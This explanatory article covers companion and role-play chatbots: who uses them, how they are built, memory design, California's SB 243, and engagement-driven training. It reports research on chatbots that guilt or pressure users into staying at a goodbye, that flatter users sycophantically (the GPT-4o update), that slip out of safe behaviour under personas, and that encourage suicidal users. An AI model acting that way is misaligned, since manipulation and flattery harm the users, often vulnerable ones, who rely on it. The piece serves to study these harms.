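# AI companion and role-play chatbots: product design, user harms and legal liability

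## What companion and role-play chatbots are and who uses them

A companion chatbot is an AI system that can sustain a social or emotional relationship with a user across conversations. A role-play chatbot is an AI system that speaks as a fictional or user-made character, often on a platform with many characters. The two overlap, since a user who keeps returning to the same character can come to treat it as a friend or partner. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the audience of some companion products at tens of millions of active users and describes the evidence on their psychological effects as early and mixed. Parents have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of their children, and legislators in California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots.

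### Kinds of product

The main product of a dedicated companion app is a relationship with a chatbot. In Replika, for example, the user sets up a companion, names it and talks to it over weeks or months. Other platforms, such as Character.AI, let users write their own characters and talk to those that other people have published. Some companies instead add a character to an app that people already have for another reason, as Snapchat did with My AI, a chatbot in its messaging app.

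General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT belong here because some people use them as companions, often without having planned to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, compare the process to a friendship at work. Someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who will receive it, and says more when the reply is sympathetic. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of Reddit's AI companion community, where many users had not started out looking for a companion. They put emotional support at roughly 3% of all interactions with ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, out of billions of exchanges a day.

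### How a language model produces a reply

All these products run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. When a user sends a message, the product assembles one long text from the character instructions (hidden text that describes the character and how it speaks), as much of the earlier conversation as fits, and the new message. The software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given all the text so far. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete, without checking the reply against the facts at any step.

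Developers train the model further to make its answers helpful and safe, but Bengio and colleagues note that the mathematical objectives of training capture only part of what developers want. When testers for the nonprofit Common Sense Media tried several products for *Social AI Companions*, the chatbots often claimed to be real, to have feelings, and to eat or sleep. Text prediction helps explain these claims, since a model that continues a human character's lines will tend to write what a human would say.

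### The definition in California's SB 243

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines companion chatbots in a way that applies across these kinds of product. The definition covers AI systems that people can talk to in ordinary language, that give adaptive, human-like answers, and that are capable of meeting a user's social needs, which includes showing human traits and being able to keep up a relationship over several interactions. It excludes certain business bots, certain video game bots and simple voice-activated speakers. *Adam's Law*, by the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), explains that a second statute, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, keeps the same definition.

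A homework assistant that remembers each pupil is a hard case because no exclusion fits it well. The nearest one covers bots used only for purposes such as customer service, technical assistance, or productivity and analysis related to source information. If a pupil mentions a quarrel with a friend, and the assistant consoles the pupil and asks about the quarrel the next day, it is doing more than helping with homework and has shown the abilities in the definition. An assistant that discusses only the coursework is much less likely to be covered, however good its memory, because it is hard to see which social need it could meet. The 2026 statute adds an exclusion for colleges that offer a chatbot solely for educational use, but this does not help a company that sells a tutor to schoolchildren.

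How much memory matters is debatable. The Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* that SB 243, unlike a New York law of the same year, does not mention retaining a user's history, which makes it slightly broader. Eichen and Leong nevertheless treat the ability to recall past interactions as part of the test. Their reading is more natural, because a system that forgets everything after each session can hardly sustain a relationship across several.

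The law's exclusion for video game characters applies only if the bot's replies are limited to the game and it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or hold a conversation on other subjects. A blacksmith character that can only haggle over swords is excluded. If the studio connects that character to an unrestricted language model and a player can talk to it about her depression, the exclusion no longer applies. The law would still cover the character only if it met the main definition, and a character that keeps no memory of the player between scenes might not.

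The exclusion names customer service bots, but it may not cover all of them. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads single-interaction bots for customer service and technical support as exempt. Before the governor signed the bill, another firm, Crowell & Moring, warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that the definition could capture website chatbots and virtual assistants. Both can be right, because the exemption applies to a bot "used only for" such work. An airline's refund bot is exempt, but a shop assistant may not be if it has a name, a personality and a memory, and will chat about the customer's weekend. It is also unclear whether the operator's purpose or the customers' actual behaviour determines what the bot is used for.

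Apart from that exclusion, the definition depends on what a system can do, not on how a company advertises it. An operator could escape a test based on marketing by renaming its companion an assistant, and such a test would miss people who gradually start confiding in a tool they opened for work. But the capability test leaves makers of ordinary tools unsure whether the law covers them. Shi and colleagues describe SB 243 as focused on platforms for companionship and want lawmakers to make clear that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are covered. Eichen and Leong think the existing wording is already likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The text supports their reading, because most current assistants can remember and console a user.

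### Some legal vocabulary

SB 243 adds new duties and leaves older law in force. The lawsuits over deaths and injuries rest mostly on that older law. A tort is a wrong, other than a broken contract, for which the injured person can sue. To prove negligence, the tort of carelessness, the plaintiff (the person suing) must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, fell short of it, and so caused harm. Under strict liability, the plaintiff need not prove carelessness. In a product case, the plaintiff must prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, although many courts still consider reasonableness when they judge a design or a warning.

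A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's factual allegations and legal claims. The allegations are untested at that point. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case early because the claims would fail even if the allegations were true. If the judge denies the motion, the case can continue, but the plaintiff has not yet proved anything. Many cases end in a settlement, in which the plaintiff agrees to drop the claims, usually in return for money. The defendant seldom admits fault, and no court decides whether the allegations were true.

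### Who uses them

Estimates of how many young Americans use AI for companionship or emotional support range from 12% to 72%. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and 52% were regular users, meaning a few times a month or more. *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, reported that 19.2% of adolescents and young adults had gone to a chatbot for advice or help with their feelings. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from AI.

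Newer surveys include Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which covers younger children as well as teenagers, and Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), which covers adults. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a 16-country survey by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital.

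| Survey | Respondents | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 1,060 US teenagers, 13 to 17 | 30 April to 14 May 2025 | How often do you interact with AI companions? | 72% ever, 52% regularly |
| Pew Research Center, teenagers | 1,458 US teenagers, 13 to 17 | 25 September to 9 October 2025 | Have you ever used chatbots for each of these purposes? | 16% casual conversation, 12% emotional support or advice |
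| RAND | 1,009 people in the US, 12 to 21 | November 2025 | Have you used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed? | 19.2% |
| Pew Research Center, adults | US adults | 17 to 23 February 2026 | Do you ever use chatbots for emotional support? | about 10%, and 20% of those under 30 |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | 1,204 US children, 9 to 17 | 18 to 26 March 2026 | How often do you use AI to discuss feelings or personal problems? | 37% of AI users, ever |
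| Gallup, in Gault | over 16,000 people, 15 to 22, in 16 countries | published November 2026 | Have you used AI as a companion? | 33% |
| Liu and colleagues, in Bengio and colleagues | 404 regular companion users | published 2025 | Why do you keep using it? | mostly fun and curiosity |

News reports often mix these numbers. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, gave the 72%, 52% and 19.2% figures in neighbouring paragraphs, where a reader could easily mistake them for competing estimates of the same thing.

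The 72% figure is based on a broad definition of AI companions. *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (Axios, 2025) reported that the researchers described them as digital friends or characters that a person can text or talk with at any time. The researchers counted ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them as companions, but told respondents to leave out homework helpers. Robb, one of the survey's researchers, told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers might have confused companions with the language models behind them.

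Confusion with ChatGPT cannot be the whole explanation, though. A few months later Pew found that only 64% of teenagers used chatbots of any kind, according to Courthouse News, so even if all of them had told Common Sense Media that they used a companion, its figure would have been 64%, not 72%. The rest of the gap may come from teenagers who do not think of a fictional character as a chatbot, or from the sample. The method note in EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025) shows that 341 of the 1,060 interviews came from a nonprobability panel, whose members were not selected at random. The 72% is best read as an upper limit on the share of teenagers who have tried something like a companion. The one-third in EMARKETER's title is closer to what most people mean by companionship.

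RAND counted anyone who had sought help from a chatbot while in distress, whichever product they used. Its 19.2% therefore includes a student who once asked ChatGPT about exam nerves but excludes one who role-plays a romance every evening and never asks for advice. The share was 13.1% a year earlier. Seeking help this way was more common at ages 18 to 21 than at 12 to 17, which may partly explain why RAND's figure is higher than Pew's 12%.

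The 37% in the 2026 Common Sense Media survey is a share of children who use AI, or about 32% of all those surveyed. It also includes rare use. Only 13% of AI users discussed their feelings with AI at least weekly, and 5% of all children would turn to a chatbot first. For adults, Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) gives a figure of 27% of American internet users. This is much higher than Pew's figure, but it covers "significant emotional or social" use, a wider category than emotional support.

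Company data show far smaller percentages. OpenAI found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, a figure Bengio and colleagues cite. With some 700 million weekly users, that would be about a million people.

### Why people use them

In the survey of 404 regular users, enjoyment and curiosity about chatbots were the most common reasons for continuing to use a companion, ahead of passing the time and reducing stress. Some users were looking for companionship. The survey did not include people who had tried a companion and given it up, who may have had different reasons. It also can't be used to estimate how common companions are, since everyone in it already had one.

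Loneliness is linked to some of this use. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 45% of AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. Gallup also found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend. Researchers on both surveys acknowledged that the results can't establish whether lonely people turn to chatbots, chatbots make people lonelier, or something else causes both.

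Shi and colleagues offer more practical reasons. A chatbot is available at any hour, and confiding in it carries less risk of embarrassment or of burdening a friend. That fits RAND's finding that 63% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. Of the same group, 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers cautioned that this might reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter users more than the quality of the advice.

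## Building a character: instructions, memory and the underlying model

Up to three parties shape what a companion chatbot writes: the company that trained the language model, the platform that runs the product, and the user who wrote the character. The model's input includes the character instructions, the recent conversation, and sometimes stored facts about the user. After the model responds, the platform's software may choose among several candidate replies, filter the chosen one, and turn it into speech or animation.

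### The base model

A platform can rent a model from a company such as OpenAI, run one that anyone can download, or train its own. A rented model is quick to set up and comes with its maker's safety training, but the maker can change or withdraw the model. A downloaded model changes only when the platform changes it, but the platform has to make up for any gaps in the model's safety training.

A platform can give its model a personality through prompting, in which written instructions describe the character, or fine-tuning, in which further training builds the character into the model (Deng, Xie and colleagues, *Beyond Her*, 2026). A fine-tuned model stays in character better, but fine-tuning requires too much data and computing power for a site where any user can publish a character in minutes. Character.AI and similar platforms therefore rely mainly on prompting.

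The safety of a companion chatbot depends heavily on the underlying model. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the same 1,300 combinations of user, character and situation. Another model played the user and pressed for a particular harmful behaviour, such as manipulation or encouragement of self-harm. The share of seven-turn conversations that contained the behaviour ranged from 5% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 58% for Qwen3-32B. Models with public weights did not consistently do better or worse than closed ones. MiMo V2.6 Pro, which anyone can download, averaged 7% across all conversation lengths, while the closed Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite averaged 41%.

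### Character instructions

On Character.AI, a character's author can write a short description, a greeting, a long description of up to 500 characters and a definition of up to 32,000 characters. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) collected 2.1 million English greetings from the site. Only 33% of the chatbots had a long description and 4% a definition, though the crawler read public pages, so hidden definitions would have counted as missing. Even so, many authors seem to write little more than an opening scene, which leaves the model to generate the rest. That scene can still define the user's relationship with the character, and the greetings often gave the user less power than the other figures in the story.

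Some character instructions stay in the model's context longer than others. SillyTavern's *Character Design*, a guide to an open-source role-play program that works with many models, explains that the program sends the character's name, description, personality and scenario to the model with every message. It sends the greeting only once, and by default it drops the example dialogue as the chat fills the context window. If an author used only example dialogue to show the character stepping out of the story for a user in real distress, the model would lose that guidance in a long chat. SillyTavern also lets a character file replace the program's main instructions. A commercial platform has good reason to keep control of those instructions itself.

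The instructions a character's creator writes may matter less for safety than the product around them. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, ran 20-turn conversations between simulated suicidal users and several chatbots. On Character.AI, three characters using the same default model produced at least five instances of harmful behaviour in 85% of conversations for a best friend, 87% for a bullying cheerleader and 93% for a therapist. The rate was 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers could not tell whether training, hidden instructions or other controls caused the failures. The general-purpose assistants also ran without a character, so role-play itself may explain some of the gap.

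### Memory

A language model retains nothing between replies. Anything it appears to remember is text that the software has added to its input again, and the platform decides which text to include.

One option is to save facts only when the user signals that they matter. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, relied on strong cues such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI said these notes tended to go stale, and in April 2025 it let the model draw on past chats as well. Automatic memory can catch things nobody thinks to save, but users have less idea of what it holds. The programmer Simon Willison preferred Claude's version, which showed users when it searched old conversations. Users often have some control over memory. Character.AI lets them pin messages and edit the facts it collects about characters, Blockchain News reported, and OpenAI lets parents manage memory settings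 on a linked teenager's account.

Suppose a model has a context window of 8,000 tokens, the size that Storychat's *User Guide* lists for free users of that role-play app. The character instructions take up 1,000 tokens, and each exchange, meaning one message and its reply, takes up 150, so the window has room for 46 exchanges. In the fifth exchange, the user writes that she has thought about killing herself. From the 51st exchange onwards, that message is outside the window. In the 60th, she writes that she has found a new home for her cat and finally feels calm. This is a possible warning sign when read with the earlier message, but it sounds like good news on its own.

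| Memory design | What the model reads at exchange 60 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recent conversation only | Exchanges 15 to 60 | The disclosure is gone |
| 64,000-token window | All 60 exchanges | Each reply costs more, and the disclosure is one message among many |
| Facts saved at the user's request | Recent exchanges and the saved facts | Few people would ask a chatbot to save this |
| 500-token running summary | The summary and the last 43 exchanges | The summary may say only that she "felt low" |
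| Search of old messages | Recent exchanges and older ones that resemble the new message | A search prompted by a cat may not find a message about suicide |
| 50-token safety note added to the instructions | The note and the last 46 exchanges | A false alarm follows the user, and the platform stores sensitive health information |

The safety note takes up the least space of the reliable designs here, and no exchange has to be dropped to fit it in. It works only if the platform detects the disclosure. The larger window would also solve the problem, but platforms may charge for it. Storychat's paid tiers start with 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and the guide lists allowances for summaries and pinned memories with the two most expensive tiers.

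But more memory is not always safer. Shi and colleagues argue that memory across sessions makes a chatbot feel familiar and speeds up attachment, and they want regulators to cap such memory in emotionally supportive conversations. A strict cap would also erase the cat owner's disclosure, though lawmakers could avoid that by exempting safety notes.

### Choosing, filtering and presenting the reply

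The software can ask the model for one reply or several. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words. A low temperature gives steady, repetitive prose, and a higher one gives livelier, less predictable replies. When the model produces several replies, a scoring program can pick the safest, the one most in character, or the one most likely to keep the user talking, depending on what the platform trained it to reward. SillyTavern instead lets the user swipe between alternative replies. This suits collaborative fiction, but a user can also swipe past cautious replies until the model produces one that goes along with the story.

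A filter is usually a separate model that labels the user's message, the reply or both. The platform can then block the text, request another reply or show a crisis line. Fiction makes filtering difficult. Deng and colleagues built a replica of Character.AI and had 102 adults chat on it for a week. They used a filter and human checks to label the conversations. Of the 17,305 exchanges, about 10% contained violence and 70 (0.4%) concerned self-harm. Blocking all violence would have interrupted many adventure stories, but a more permissive filter would still have had to find the exchanges about self-harm.

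Standard filters also miss harm in how a character treats the user, such as "Stay in tonight, I'm all you need", which contains no forbidden word. Liao, Li and colleagues gave two widely available filters, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, a list of harms specific to companions. They scored the filters out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of harms a filter finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Both scored zero on control, manipulation, infidelity and disregard for the user. The researchers' own filter, trained on failed companion conversations, scored 78 on control and 76 on infidelity, but only 46 on manipulation and 24 on disregard.

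The voice or avatar is added last, and either the platform or the user may choose it. Speech makes replies harder to filter, because checking the whole reply before speaking causes a pause, while speaking as the model generates text means that each sentence has to be checked without the one that follows.

### What staying in character does to safety

Role-play requires a model to write things it would not write as an assistant. A villain has to make threats, and a widow in a tragedy may talk about wanting to die. This becomes dangerous when the user stops playing. A user who tells a knight in a fantasy story, "I don't want to be here any more," may be speaking in character or about themselves. Everything earlier in the context window is fiction, so if the instructions also forbid the model to break character, it will most likely reply as the knight.

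Futurism reporters found a character called "Angel to Dead" that acted offended when a tester wanted help from humans and discouraged the tester from calling a suicide hotline (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). This was a single conversation, so it does not show how often this happens.

Controlled tests confirm that a role can weaken a model's refusals. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) put harmful questions to three downloadable models, which gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. When the instructions first assigned a persona likely to comply, such as an extremist who promotes violence, the rate rose to between 65% and 89%. Those personas came from a collection of deliberate attacks, so ordinary characters should weaken refusals less. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and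 colleagues (2025) used eight established fictional characters and still found that models in character were more likely to comply with harmful requests, and also more likely to refuse harmless ones.

A kind character can also do harm. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) collected 1,674 exchanges between simulated users and Replika in 25 high-risk scenarios. It found that replies that were supportive or mirrored the user's mood could reinforce harmful behaviour.

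Designers can include a permanent instruction telling the model to drop the role when a user seems to be in real distress. They can also leave that decision to a separate model that reads the conversation without playing the character. The second design is more robust because the model making the decision isn't following the character instructions. Either design will disrupt ordinary dark fiction if the threshold for dropping the role is too low.

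### Persona drift

Persona drift is a gradual change in a model's behaviour away from its assigned or default role. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. A common explanation is that the instructions influence the model less as the rest of the text grows.

Drift does not always make a model less safe. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran seven models through dialogues of more than 100 rounds, all short enough to fit in the context window. The models still drifted out of character, so lost text cannot be the cause. As they returned to their default behaviour, they refused more of the unsafe requests.

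Lu and colleagues found the opposite movement, away from the assistant character, in some conversations. They took a model's average internal activity when it answered as an ordinary assistant and subtracted its average when it played other roles. They used the difference, which they called the "Assistant Axis", to measure how assistant-like each reply was. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, without assigning the model any role. The models stayed close to the assistant when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. In a separate case, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

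The two findings are compatible because the experiments differed. Luz de Araujo and colleagues began with a character and filled the conversation with interview questions or everyday tasks, whereas Lu and colleagues began with an assistant and, in the therapy-like conversations, paired it with a distressed user. A companion chat often combines a character with an emotional user, so neither experiment shows which way the model will drift there. The length of a conversation may matter less than its content. In Lu and colleagues' data, the user's latest message largely predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis, suggesting that a model can shift quickly when the subject changes.

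In *CompanionSafe*, the average share of unsafe conversations across ten models rose from 9.8% with one turn to 28.1% with seven. But a conversation counted as unsafe if it contained at least one unsafe reply, so longer conversations had more chances to be counted. If every reply carried an independent 9.8% risk of being unsafe, about 51% of seven-turn conversations would be unsafe. The rise therefore does not prove that the models got worse as conversations went on, though it does show that a one-turn test misses many failures.

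Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy, which they call activation capping. At chosen layers of the model, it applies the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal activity and v is the direction towards the assistant. The rule raises the activity along v to a minimum, τ, whenever it falls below that level. In two models, this cut harmful answers to the persona attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. None of those tests measured role-play, and pulling a model back towards the assistant could make a companion's character less distinctive. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a platform that rents its model usually lacks.

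Shortening the conversation is simpler but may not work. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of 23 models in long coding sessions, found that replacing old text with a summary did not reliably reset drift.

### Human-like traits

Designers also decide how human a character should seem. A character's claims to have feelings and its first-person backstory come from training or from the character instructions, and a platform can forbid them there. The interface creates any typing delay, since the software could show the finished reply at once. The platform sends unprompted messages by running the model on a timer. SillyTavern offers authors a placeholder that inserts how long the user has been silent, such as "4 hours" or "1 day", so that a character can remark on the absence.

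These traits make fiction more convincing, and they may also strengthen attachment. De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that people become attached to companions because they respond, seem to understand, are always available and rarely judge. A chatbot that expresses its own needs gives users another reason to become attached, because they start to feel responsible for it. De Freitas would keep the empathy and availability but stop chatbots from simulating distress when a user tries to leave.

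The general idea has better evidence behind it than any one trait does. In a study that De Freitas reviews, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships, but people who want a close bond may be more likely to choose Replika. Lee and Joseph cite research in which users who saw Replika as more human-like were more attached to it, though attachment could also make a chatbot seem more human. Some users took Replika's expressions of worry as a sign of a balanced relationship, and others found them a stressful responsibility.

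Experiments can show cause and effect, but they have not yet isolated the effects of individual traits. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) tested four models for 13 human-like behaviours, then compared the perceptions of 1,101 people who had talked to either a highly or a minimally human-like system. The experiment varied many behaviours at once and measured how human the system seemed, not whether people grew attached to it. De Freitas's review does not cover typing delays or unprompted messages, so the case against those two features rests more on theory than on data.

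## Training the chatbot to hold attention, and charging for it

Software that picks among several candidate replies needs a way to score them. Paying people to judge replies is slow and expensive, so a company can instead use its chat logs, which already record whether a user wrote back, asked for a different reply or returned the next day.

### Learning from chat logs

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, published an early and unusually detailed account of the method. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, a downloadable language model, and trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it dull. They then gathered 50 million extracts from users' conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply and paired with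 a record of what the user did next.

That record supplied the labels. If the user went on to send at least a set number of messages, the reply got the label 1, and otherwise it got 0. A second, much smaller model, known as a reward model, learned to predict the label y from the reply r and the conversation before it:

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, earlier conversation)

For each new message, the chatbot wrote four replies and the software showed the user the one with the highest R. This technique, called best-of-N sampling, does not change the chatbot itself. A company can instead use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot until it tends to write high-scoring replies. The chatbot then needs to write only one reply per message, but the change is harder to undo because it is part of the model.

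Chai ran A/B tests, in which a company assigns users at random to different versions of a product. A reward model trained on 12 million examples to predict whether the user would continue made conversations 51% longer on average. Choosing from eight replies instead of four added about 7%, at twice the computing cost. In a 30-day test, the researchers compared three reward models with the same chatbot running without one:

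| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies predicted to keep the user talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Users usually ask for a different reply because they disliked the first one, so avoiding replies that prompt such requests probably improved the chatbot in a way that brought people back. A company that wants to keep customers for months therefore has a commercial reason not to maximise the length of each chat.

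The abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in the results is about 54%, and part of that gain came from switching to a differently trained version of GPT-J. The retention figures are relative changes, so they do not show how many users stayed. The tests measured only use and satisfaction with replies, not whether people were better off.

Later disclosures reveal less about what the training rewards. Character.AI's chief executive told a court in 2026 that the company now trains downloadable models further instead of building its own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), but that statement does not identify the training objective. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Character.AI designed its characters to put engagement before children's wellbeing. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer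 protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement. Shi and colleagues write that current platforms reward time spent, message volume and return visits. The incentives make this likely, though outsiders can seldom check it.

### Scoring a goodbye

Suppose a user with a job interview in the morning writes, "I'm going to bed, good night." The chatbot produces four replies. One model estimates the probability that the user will send another message, and a second estimates the probability that the user will feel pressured to stay.

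| Candidate reply | Another message | Feels pressured | Continuation only | Small penalty | Large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good night. Sleep well." | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| "Good night, and good luck tomorrow." | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | **0.06** |
| "Good night! What time is the interview?" | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.30 | **0.23** | 0.02 |
| "Already? I'll be so lonely without you." | 0.45 | 0.80 | **0.45** | 0.05 | −1.15 |

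If the only goal is to keep the conversation going, a guilt-inducing reply will score highest, because a user who feels guilty is more likely to write back with an apology or reassurance. This can happen without anyone instructing the chatbot to make users feel guilty, as long as it occasionally produces such a reply for the reward model to select.

The small penalty subtracts half the probability of pressure from the score. The guilt-inducing reply drops to third place, but the top-scoring reply is still a question that keeps a tired user talking. The large penalty subtracts twice that probability, and the top-scoring reply becomes one that wishes the user luck and lets the conversation end. The size of the penalty therefore matters as much as whether the company includes one.

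A penalty also works only if pressure can be detected, and even the specialised filter in *CompanionSafe* did poorly at detecting manipulation. A company could avoid having to detect it by rewarding the chatbot when the user returns the next day, instead of when they send another message that night. This would favour the good-luck message if kindness brings people back, but the lonely one if guilt does.

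### What companion apps do at the goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how users' goodbyes to chatbots play out in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, and found farewells in between 11% and 23% of conversations in three sets of chat logs. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

In the audit, GPT-4o played a user who chatted for four exchanges and then announced that it was leaving. The researchers ran this 200 times on each of six apps and sorted the replies by hand. Manipulative replies made up 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and unlike the others it sold no premium extras at the time.

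The contrast suggests that the business model matters, but one app is weak evidence. Chai had published its engagement training, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. The audit also cannot show where the manipulative replies came from. They could come from engagement training, the character instructions, or the model's imitation of clingy lovers in fiction.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each participant chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other adults read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

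| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | n/a | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
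| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as before | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. The abstract's figure of up to 14 times more engagement fits only the number of messages, which was about one for every four people after the neutral goodbye. The tactics added at most a little over a minute to the time people stayed.

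Fear of missing out worked best because it made people curious. If one of the four replies in the worked example had hinted at a secret, it would probably have beaten the lonely reply. Fear of missing out also did not raise people's intention to quit, so a company that watches only complaints and cancellations may never notice a problem. Neediness and restraint raised both the intention to quit and people's willingness to warn others about the app.

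Some users kept typing because they were angry, and enjoyment did not explain the extra engagement. Anger was linked to more messages and more words but not to more time, which fits the short rebukes the researchers found in a sample of the conversations. One user called the chatbot a weirdo. About a third of those in the restraint group reacted negatively. Across all the tactics, 43% of the users who wrote back did so politely, and 75% repeated that they wanted to leave.

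Guilt did not explain it either, perhaps because the participants had only just met Jessie. A follow-up with 1,160 adults found that the fear-of-missing-out message worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, but neither is long enough to form a bond. In a later review, De Freitas predicts that simulated distress will be better at keeping users in the chat as they become more attached. If that is right, these experiments understate the effect of guilt on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

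### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so is misleading or against the user's interests. The same kind of training can cause it, because people tend to approve of replies that agree with them. The best-known case involved a general-purpose assistant.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot praising foolish business plans and supporting a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

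In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Results from its standard tests and from an A/B test with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the model.

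Chai trained on whether people kept typing, while OpenAI added a signal from ratings that users chose to give. Ratings still reflect how a reply felt at that moment, though they seem a better guide to what users want. For example, someone might give a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan before they can know how the business will do.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in conversations designed to provoke them. Such a test is useful for comparing models but does not measure how often flattery occurs in everyday use.

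OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, restored it for paying users within days after protests from people who had grown fond of it, and retired it from the app in February 2026. De Freitas describes an analysis of Reddit posts about the switch to GPT-5 and about Replika's earlier removal of erotic role-play. After both changes, users who had written of the chatbot as someone they were attached to were more likely than others to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back. Correcting a harmful trait after release can therefore hurt the users who depend on the chatbot most, which is a reason to test for such traits before release.

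### Subscriptions, advertising and paid intimacy

Companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, over 12 times what they earned in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). They charge in three main ways, and each gives the company a different reason to keep people chatting.

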